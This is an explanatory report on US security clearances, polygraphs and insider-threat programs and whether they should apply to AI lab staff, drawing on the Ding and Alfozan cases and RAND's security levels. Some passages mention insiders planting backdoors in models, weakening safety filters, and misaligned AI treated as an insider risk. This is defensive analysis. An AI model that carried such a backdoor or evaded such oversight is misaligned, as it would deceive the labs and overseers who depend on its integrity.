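# Security clearances, polygraphs and insider-threat programs for AI lab staff

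## How the United States vets people with secrets, and what an AI lab has to protect

Personnel vetting is the set of checks an organisation uses to decide whether to trust a person with access to something valuable, and whether to keep trusting them. The United States government vets millions of civil servants, soldiers and contractors. It grants them security clearances, gives some of them polygraph ("lie detector") examinations, searches records about them for as long as they hold a clearance, and monitors what they do on classified computers. It also carries out counterintelligence, the work of detecting and defeating foreign spies.

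The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now hold secrets that foreign intelligence services have good reason to want. The most obvious are model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and unpublished knowledge of how to build one. Thousands of people work at these labs, many of them foreign nationals. Some proposals would put staff through government clearances. Others would have the labs do their own vetting, with stricter checks for more sensitive jobs. A third group would focus less on judging people and more on limiting what any one person can access. All of these proposals borrow from the government's system or react against it.

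### From the form to the clearance

A federal agency, or a contractor the government has approved for classified work, must sponsor a person for a job that requires a clearance before they can apply for one. With narrow exceptions, the person must be a US citizen. The candidate then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages that covers ten years of addresses and jobs, as well as relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of mental-health history. Lying on the form is a federal crime.

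Investigators, most of whom work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, then check the candidate's answers. For a Secret clearance, they rely mainly on record checks with police, courts, credit bureaus and past employers. For Top Secret, they also interview the candidate and talk to neighbours, colleagues and others who know the person. They compile their findings in a file for someone else to evaluate.

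An adjudicator applies one standard for the whole executive branch, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). This is Directive 4 of the Security Executive Agent, a title held by the Director of National Intelligence. The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. They apply to a contractor's engineer as well as a civil servant, because the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) now incorporates them.

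Each guideline pairs conduct that can raise a concern with circumstances that can ease it. Under the guideline on foreign influence, for example, a candidate with a sister abroad can still be cleared, but contact with her counts against the candidate if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. The adjudicator considers which country she lives in and whether that country targets Americans for their secrets. Ties to the United States can ease the concern if they are deep and long-standing enough to settle any conflict of loyalties.

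The adjudicator is then supposed to weigh the whole person: how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, why they did it, whether it exposes them to coercion, and whether they are likely to do it again. One serious problem can be enough for a refusal. In milder cases the adjudicator can approve the candidate with a warning, or with an exception if some safeguard would contain the risk. But eligibility must be "clearly consistent" with the national interest, and the adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the candidate. A refusal may therefore mean only that the adjudicator could not rule out a concern, rather than that the candidate is disloyal.

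A favourable decision makes the person eligible up to a certain level, based on how much harm a leak could do. The executive order on classification describes that harm as "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is a set of walled-off compartments, mostly for material about intelligence sources and methods, though people often speak of it as a fourth and higher level. To enter a compartment, a person normally needs Top Secret eligibility, a specific need for the material, a briefing and a signed nondisclosure agreement, and then has to read the material in a specially secured room. A clearance does not by itself give anyone access, and even an ordinary Secret document goes only to people who need it for their work.

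### The polygraph

Many people with Secret and Top Secret clearances never take a polygraph. Certain agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and certain sensitive programs require one in addition to the investigation. *Security Executive Agent*, from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, lists a separate directive for polygraphs, Directive 2, revised in September 2020.

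The polygraph examiner attaches sensors that track breathing, sweating and blood pressure, goes over the questions with the subject beforehand, and then asks them while the instrument records. The idea is that someone who lies in answer to a question that matters will react more strongly to it than to the others. Scientists have long disputed how far this is true. Examiners also use the interviews before and after the recording to draw out admissions, which can go into the file like any other fact.

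The government uses two kinds of polygraph examination, which differ in what the examiner may ask about. A counterintelligence-scope polygraph covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure of classified information, hidden foreign contacts and malicious misuse of government computer systems. A full-scope polygraph, officially called "expanded scope" and informally "lifestyle", adds crime, drug use and falsified security forms, so a lab employee who took one would face questions about much of their private life. Under Directive 4, an agency may not take action against someone solely on the examiner's technical reading of the charts from either examination, and must also have other significant information.

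### After the clearance

The government used to reinvestigate Top Secret holders about every five years and Secret holders about every ten. In between, it relied largely on people to report their own problems. Continuous vetting is meant to close that gap. Computers routinely check criminal, financial, terrorism and other records on clearance holders. If a check turns up an arrest or a bankruptcy, for example, an analyst confirms that the alert concerns the right person and decides whether it matters. Continuous vetting followed a narrower version called continuous evaluation and is part of a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0.

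Under Directive 3, clearance holders must still report things such as foreign travel and certain foreign contacts. When damaging information surfaces, adjudicators ask whether the person volunteered it, told the whole truth and sought help. Because the system depends heavily on candour, concealing a debt can damage a career more than the debt itself.

An insider-threat program is an organisation's standing arrangement for gathering and acting on signs that someone inside may do harm. President Obama ordered federal agencies that handle classified networks to set up such programs in 2011, after the soldier Chelsea Manning passed a mass of classified documents to WikiLeaks, and the government later extended the duty to cleared contractors. A small team combines information that would otherwise stay in separate offices, such as a dispute known to human resources, an odd pattern of badge entries,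 a security violation or a large download, each of which may mean little on its own. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the official definition of insider threat from the government's National Insider Threat Task Force, which covers harm that a person does "wittingly or unwittingly". The program therefore covers careless employees as well as traitors, and part of the team's job is to step in early when someone is in trouble.

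The team gets much of its information from user activity monitoring, which records and analyses what people do on an organisation's computers. On classified networks, this can include keystrokes, screen captures, emails, chats and copies of the files a person opens or moves. The team can look for behaviour that is unusual for that person or job, such as an engineer suddenly opening another group's files at night, and can review someone's past activity once they come under suspicion.

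Insider-threat teams watch employees for signs of trouble, while counterintelligence officers study who a foreign intelligence service's officers are, what it has told them to obtain and whom they have been meeting. The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States. A tip from a defector, or surveillance of a foreign intelligence officer, can expose an employee whose own record looks clean. Counterintelligence staff also brief people before they travel and teach them to recognize a recruitment approach.

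### Entry, change and reach

These measures answer different questions, and arguments about vetting go wrong when people treat them as one. The SF-86, the investigation and the adjudication concern whether a person is trustworthy on entry. Continuous vetting, reporting rules and activity monitoring concern whether that has changed, which it can: people fall into debt, fall in love, or come to hate their employer. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, keep the two apart when they define the purpose of personnel security as making sure that people with access "are trustworthy and remain trustworthy". (A polygraph can serve on either occasion.)

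Need-to-know rules and compartments restrict what a person can reach, which is separate from judging their character. They limit the damage if that judgment was wrong, or if someone blackmails a loyal employee or takes over their laptop.

Sources disagree about how much to rely on employees' integrity and how much on security controls. According to the Security Executive Agent's guidelines, "No amount of oversight or security procedures can replace the self-discipline and integrity" of the individual. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a research organisation that does much work for the US government, leans towards controls. Its critical measures against insiders include cutting the number of people with authorised access to the weights and forcing those who remain to use software that makes copying difficult. Which approach is right can depend on the asset. An employer has to rely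 on integrity to protect a secret that employees must know to do their job, but can use controls to protect a file on a server.

### What an insider at an AI lab could do

The most obvious harm is someone copying the model's weights. A thief who has them no longer needs the training data, the research staff or the enormous computing budget that produced them. RAND explains that the thief would still need the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND priced that computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The lab's safeguards and monitoring would no longer apply to the stolen copy. But a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so unauthorised copying is comparatively easy to notice or block.

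Research secrets are much more compact than model weights. RAND notes that an engineer can leave with an architecture in their head, and that many more people need to know the architecture than need to touch the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study on this problem, says some of the field's most valuable ideas could leak in a party conversation. The experts consulted for the study gave the example of the attention mechanism behind today's language models. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

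That last point needs qualifying, because a training recipe is worth little to a buyer without chips, data and engineers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that rivals independently discover some ideas within weeks. This makes it awkward to vet people for access to research secrets. Many people know something useful, and the value of what each of them knows is hard to estimate and keeps changing.

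An insider could also sabotage a model or its safeguards, for example by corrupting training data, weakening the filters that stop the model from helping with weapons, or planting a hidden behaviour for later use. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants backdoors for use in wartime. He points out that this would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has less reason than the country to pay for protection. Sabotage doesn't require removing any data, so a monitoring system that looks for large outgoing files would not detect it.

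An insider who steals and damages nothing can still help an outsider get in by lending a password, plugging in a device, describing how the security team works or vouching for a visitor. Martin and Mercer count such help among the standard harms, and they consider insiders most dangerous when a capable outside power recruits and directs them.

### How a foreign service gets to the staff

RAND's 2024 study lists five human-intelligence routes to the model weights: bribery and other willing cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, pressure through the organisation, and access that the organisation approves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain how several of these work.

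A foreign officer can extort someone who has no guilty secret by talking them into a small breach that seems harmless, revealing afterwards that it was a serious offence, and threatening to report them unless they keep cooperating. In extreme cases, extortion involves threats against family members. In candidate placement, the foreign service first trains its own agent, then helps that person become a strong applicant for a sensitive job. The agent may have begun preparing long before the service picked its target, so a check of recent history may find nothing false. Pressure through the organisation targets the company rather than an employee. An investor offers an investment or a grant that looks innocent and later uses it to force access. A background check on a researcher would not detect this, so RAND recommends vetting investors at the higher of its security levels.

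For research secrets, the 2026 study adds seduction, former employees and elicitation. In elicitation, an intelligence officer steers a friendly technical conversation, perhaps at a conference dinner, until the researcher reveals something they did not know was sensitive. The researcher has betrayed nobody and would pass a loyalty test. The experts RAND consulted consistently named human intelligence as their top concern.

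### RAND's security levels

Much of the debate about AI labs uses a scale that RAND introduced in its 2024 study. Each security level (SL) is defined by the strongest attacker that a system protecting model weights should probably withstand, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Upper end of the attacker's resources | Examples of staff and access measures added |
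|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers taking opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Regular mandatory training, drills |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far less money but real access | Insider-threat program |
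| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Advanced insider-threat program, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI, supervised access for everyone |

People who propose treating AI like nuclear weapons design have SL5 in mind. RAND's deliberately hedged definition is protection that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the few operations that the world's strongest states make their top priority. Except where a model is in live use, its weights would sit on a network with no outside connection, inside a heavily guarded site, behind eight independent layers of security. Rules on removing data would be strict enough to stop even an approved employee from carrying much out of the room,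 and security would take priority over keeping the service running. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve this and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would add cleared personnel "or an equivalent verification process", a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site.

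The scale rests on expert judgment, not a measured rate of theft. RAND interviewed 32 people for the 2024 study, including two insider-threat specialists. The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale covers theft and copying but not the integrity of models, so a lab could reach SL4 or SL5 for its weights without having shown that it could stop an employee from sabotaging them.

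### Why a clearance does not automatically apply

Most work at an AI lab is not classified. A clearance governs access to classified information, and under the executive order on classification the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Weights that a private company trains with its own money do not meet that test just because a foreign state wants them. Directive 4 also covers people in "sensitive positions" who never see classified information, but only if the position is in a federal agency or supports one. An engineer who trains a commercial model usually holds neither kind of position.

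There are a growing number of exceptions. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and lab staff who handle classified material for that work need clearances in the ordinary way. One engineer may therefore need a clearance to support a model on a government network while a colleague without one works on the weights of its successor.

For everyone else, the government would need a contract, a new law or some other new authority before it could make a clearance a condition of the job. A lab can already screen its own staff, but only as a private employer under employment law. Nevo thinks serious screening of staff with access to sensitive systems may require changes to the law, including exemptions from employment rules. He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, as a precedent.

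## Insider cases at AI labs and how the labs guard against their staff now

Most of what the public knows about insiders at leading AI companies comes from two criminal cases. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of stealing trade secrets. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, awaits trial over a hidden recorder. Prosecutors have not accused either man of taking model weights.

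### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019, and he worked on technology for the supercomputers that train large AI models. When the US Department of Justice announced the first charges in March 2024, it said Ding had uploaded confidential files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

He copied data from Google's source files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, none of which required hacking. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, prosecutors said that copying the data into Apple Notes first got it past software meant to stop confidential data from leaving Google's network.

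Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and then more than 1,000 in a second indictment that the US Department of Justice announced in February 2025. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (2026) puts the stolen material at more than two thousand pages. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A reader would learn a good deal from them about building the computer that trains a frontier model, but they did not contain a model itself.

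A few weeks after the first upload, Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and prosecutors said he joined investor meetings during that time. In 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026) quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions Google's computing platform and then reads, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that he did not tell Google about either company, and that an intern used his badge several times while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office.

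Google noticed Ding in December 2023, almost nineteen months after his first upload, when he uploaded another batch of documents. According to *Chinese national Linwei Ding is accused of pilfering more than 500*, a news report from the week of his arrest, he gave the company's investigators an innocent explanation for that upload. He resigned on 26 December. Google then looked again, found signs of theft and took back his laptop and phone. FBI agents searched his home in early January 2024, and found the 500 files after obtaining a separate warrant for his personal Google accounts.

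A background check in 2019 would probably have caught nothing, because he didn't copy anything until three years later. The foreign job offer and the long trip are closer to what the government asks clearance holders to report, but he had someone else swipe his badge, so he was unlikely to have reported either one.

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts. Those counts required proof that Ding meant his theft to benefit the Chinese government, or knew that it would. The judge found that no rational jury could conclude this about the period when Ding was copying, from May 2022 to April 2023. Some of the prosecution's most striking evidence came later, including Ding's late-2023 application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai,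 in which he promised to help China match international computing power.

The judge thought the evidence of the theft itself was sufficient, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026), but the judge said it did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine, which Business Today (2026) reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports as $2,500.

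Ding is appealing. At trial, his lawyer told the jury that he never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*). In October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Later news articles, including one in Mint, still describe Ding as convicted of stealing to benefit China. That was the verdict in January, but the convictions that still stand don't establish that he stole to benefit China.

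### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, no court has tried him, and a charge is not a conviction. What follows is mostly the prosecution's account.

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen with US permanent residence, joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its product team. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room around 30 September 2026. Someone had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates. He was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

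Prosecutors have charged him only with using, or trying to use, a device to "intercept oral communications", which carries at most five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, a point his first lawyer, William Pernik, emphasised in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (2026). Pernik called the allegations "wholly out of character" and objected to the attention to his client's birthplace.

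CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes a memo opposing bail, in which prosecutors gave a fuller account. They said Alfozan had used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to work out how to build the recorder. According to the memo, his phone held photographs of another concealed recorder and of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. For more than a year he had exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a new AI project. Alfozan agreed, but not until his OpenAI stock had vested. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October.

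Prosecutors wrote in the memo that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

On 23 November prosecutors added that they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September, sorted by date and renamed by subject. He seemed to have uploaded some to Dropbox, and his phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts the recordings at more than 160 hours and says that staff found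 the device in a routine check. OpenAI thinks that device was installed on 28 September, two days before staff found it. If the prosecution is right about the files, most of the recording must have happened earlier, without anyone at the company noticing.

The defence has answered much of this. Alfozan had a US citizenship interview scheduled for 6 November, which makes a plan to flee seem less likely. Prosecutors said that a Saudi military official had booked his wife's flight out of the country after the arrest, and his lawyers replied that the official was her brother-in-law, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* (2026). The lawyers deny that he has any covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

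Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay any sum the court set, which the judge found troubling. On 24 November he agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* (2026). Alfozan said in his release motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). At the end of November, Alfozan still faced only the recording charge.

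OpenAI has said it saw no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* (2026). But prosecutors say he asked an internal AI tool about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. As an engineer on the product team, he had no obvious need for that information.

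Government vetting would probably have flagged him. Antena 3 reports that the Saudi press had celebrated him as a technology pioneer, and that the Saudi communications minister attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco. These ties were public, and an adjudicator would have counted them against him under the guideline on foreign influence. But many people with prominent friends abroad never hide a recorder in a meeting room. Ties like his might justify keeping someone out of certain meetings, which OpenAI's rules already did on paper.

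### A suit between rivals, and an older Saudi case

Staff also carry secrets from one American lab to another. Elon Musk's xAI sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, claiming that the engineer had taken confidential files to the new job. The Wall Street Journal mentioned both this suit and litigation between OpenAI and Apple over similar claims in an October 2026 article that Mint republished. These are allegations by companies that compete for the same people, so they deserve some caution. Questions about foreign relatives and travel would do little to prevent this kind of loss, because the person is moving to another American company. Limiting what engineers can download, and checking their downloads when they resign, seem more useful.

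The clearest proven case of a foreign state using an insider at a Silicon Valley company happened at Twitter rather than an AI lab. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia, and he received a 42-month sentence. Prosecutors said he passed on private data about users connected to critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A second former employee, Ali Alzabarah, left the country before prosecutors could charge him. The prosecutors in Alfozan's case cited Alzabarah in arguing against bail.

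### Screening and training

Google and OpenAI had begun to screen staff and applicants more closely by June 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* (2024), which relays a Financial Times report. The venture capital firm Sequoia had encouraged some of the companies it backs to do the same. PYMNTS does not describe what the new checks involved, how many people they covered or whether anyone failed them. It also mentions worries about growing xenophobia in an industry that employs many skilled people of Asian ancestry. Those worries persist, and since Alfozan's arrest the advocacy group Humans First has presented foreign staff at AI companies as a security risk.

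More is known about what OpenAI tells people after they join. The Journal describes a training scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, asks about work during small talk, and turns out to be a spy. Trainers have warned staff about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés, and agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. They tell employees to leave clothing with the company logo at the office, use privacy screens on public transport, and wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

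This is a sensible response to elicitation and seduction, but it helps less against an employee who means to betray the company. OpenAI says its security team includes people with experience of insider risk, but it has not said how large that group is or what it monitors. The Journal also quotes Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risk, as saying that companies often verify who someone is and then trust what they do. He has a commercial interest in this view, but Ding's case fits his description fairly well.

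### What staff at OpenAI can reach

A Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026 gives the most detailed public account of access inside OpenAI. Five people familiar with its practices said that some staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals. (One of those who sounded the alarm was the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an internal memo in 2023 about Chinese infiltration.)

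They complained mainly about how much an ordinary employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have given it some protection, but an AI agent can now search through code that dense. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

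OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights or critical details of the models. Both accounts can be true, because a company can restrict access to its weights while leaving hundreds of useful engineering ideas where any of its programmers can find them.

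Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools, and the changes were not always checked for weaknesses. The company says it now reviews the tools regularly. In August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI said they had already broken into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July and reached internal systems, including the monorepo. Checking those employees' loyalty would not have helped, because they were the victims, but a repository holding less of the company's code would have.

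Will DePue, who resigned as an OpenAI researcher in April 2026, thinks the companies' incentives explain the weakness. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, answered that the company is among the most heavily targeted organisations in the world and invests accordingly. She said its recent actions "show that program doing its job".

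### What the labs have published

The labs publish much more about the dangers of their models than about the risks from their staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, estimates that frontier companies' security is roughly equal to RAND's SL3, which is not enough to stop a state intelligence service. This is one outside observer's estimate, and nobody has published an independent audit to confirm it. The essay also criticizes companies for being generally vague about the security they would apply to their more dangerous models.

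Anthropic is more specific than most labs about its technical controls. In its February 2026 risk report, it described allowing only approved programs to run on certain machines and limiting how fast data can leave its network. The limit slows any copying of weights out of the network, including by trusted staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts both measures as steps towards SL4.

Anthropic has also been unusually open about a gap in its security. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. ASL-3 was the set of protections Anthropic applied to its more dangerous models. Clearances and counterintelligence are meant to find the kinds of insiders that the policy excluded. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the exclusion may not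 reflect its current aims.

In April 2026 an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to an outside contractor, though the group did not get a copy of the model. A vetting scheme that covered only Anthropic's own employees would have missed the contractor.

### The cases nobody sees

No public case involves an employee of a frontier lab taking the weights of a frontier model. That could mean nobody has tried, the controls on weights work, or someone succeeded without the company noticing or admitting it. People outside the labs can't tell which explanation is right because they don't know how closely the labs monitor the weights.

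The known cases also tend to involve conduct that leaves evidence. Ding left a trail of uploads, and the recorder was behind a television, where someone could find it. A researcher who explains a training method to a friend over dinner leaves no such evidence. Companies also have reasons to keep cases quiet, since they can dismiss a suspect quietly and a public trial invites awkward questions about how the person got so far. Randy Watt, a security consultant, told the Journal that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". He may be right, but the figure is a guess, and nobody can improve on it without knowing how many insiders go undetected.

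The gap in the record also makes it hard to judge how well vetting works. Google caught Ding after it noticed an upload, and OpenAI's staff found a device in a room. As far as the public knows, a background check played no part in either discovery. These cases don't show that screening fails, because if a lab turned away a foreign agent at the interview stage, there would be no theft or trial, and the lab itself might well never learn what it had avoided.

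## The case for government security clearances in AI labs

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about Chinese infiltration of OpenAI titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Later that year, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, and Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some board members, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI said the hacker had only reached Slack channels available to the whole company. That somewhat supports his complaint, because it suggests that any employee could read details of the company's best model.

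Leopold Aschenbrenner publicly argued for government security clearances in AI labs in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. He made the argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay on where AI was heading. He wants lab researchers to get clearances, undergo integrity tests and constant monitoring, and accept "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". They would all work in a SCIF, a secured room like those where officials read compartmented intelligence. *Control Plane*, a newsletter, quotes him saying on a podcast that month that "intelligence agencies need to run security for these labs".

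Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks, shares much of his view of the threat. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, asked what it would take for the government to back an effort to build AI far beyond human ability. They concluded that the labs and data centres it would rely on were vulnerable to Chinese spying and sabotage. Security had to be part of the project from the start, they argued, because public money would achieve little if a foreign intelligence service was already reading the results.

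Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, asks for less. He wants CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, to design screening for lab staff with access to sensitive systems, working with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates clearance applicants. He would also speed up clearances for some key people in the industry so that officials can tell them what foreign intelligence services are trying to do. He wants the tools to be ready before anyone decides whether to use all of them.

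### What the state can do that a lab cannot

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the value of the labs' secrets. He ranks the knowledge of how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can do, alongside the blueprints of a B-21 bomber. He estimates that stealing a lab's unpublished methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger, while American export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. If those numbers are even roughly right, the United States is working hard to protect its advantage in chips when its advantage in methods is larger. But the numbers are extrapolations from past progress, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that rivals rediscover some ideas within weeks.

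He also predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. No public case confirms the prediction, but it is hard to judge because a successful theft might never become public.

He argues that the secrets are so valuable that a state would try very hard to get them, and that no company could withstand the attempt alone. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority, even after a crash program of private security. The expert thought that reducing the chance to single digits would require more or less a government project. This is one person's estimate, though RAND also concluded that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security agencies.

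The government's most distinctive advantage is information. A lab can check an applicant's degrees, references and criminal record, but it can't find out whether a defector has named the applicant, whether the FBI has watched them meet a foreign intelligence officer, or whether a foreign intelligence service is targeting their research team. American agencies can also ask friendly governments for records that they would not give a company. Such requests help much less with China, which has no reason to help the FBI identify Chinese agents.

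California law widens the gap. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that an employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see counterintelligence assessments of themselves. The government could instead keep the intelligence and give the lab only a recommendation about access, but the lab would then have to act on it without being able to examine the reasons behind it.

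Aschenbrenner also wants to use the government's power to threaten leakers with prison. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime, and Linwei Ding was convicted of it, so the change would be one of degree. But Ding's espionage convictions were thrown out over the question of whom he meant to benefit. Under the Espionage Act, someone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it can face ten years in prison, and prosecutors need not prove any wish to help a foreign state. The case against Ding would have been easier to prove if Google's files had been classified.

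Competition also discourages labs from tightening security, since a company that accepts a 10% slowdown to do so may lose to a rival that doesn't. Aschenbrenner would impose the same friction on every lab, arguing that the country is better off with a lead that grows at 90% of full speed than with one that foreign spies steal entirely. The percentages are illustrative, and he has no measurement of how a clearance requirement would affect research. His argument would support any strict rule that applied to every lab, including one about access controls, and doesn't depend on the government having any special ability to judge character.

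One of Aschenbrenner's own examples is evidence against the need for clearances. Quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street have secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and they keep them without government vetting. Aschenbrenner accepts that labs could do the same against ordinary economic espionage, but he thinks they would fail once China devoted billions of dollars and thousands of people to stealing their secrets. In 2024, he did not believe China was doing this yet. So how soon someone thinks labs need clearances depends a lot on how soon they expect China to make that effort.

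The government's own security record also complicates the argument. Aschenbrenner notes that hackers stole 22 million security clearance files from the US government, which contain information a foreign intelligence officer would want before approaching someone. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect, but argues that nobody else has the infrastructure or the experience. That may be true, but requiring every frontier researcher to complete the SF-86 would also create a very useful set of files that foreign intelligence services could steal.

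### How a lab would enter the system

A company needs its own facility clearance before its staff can do classified work. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for a contract that requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company under the industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117.

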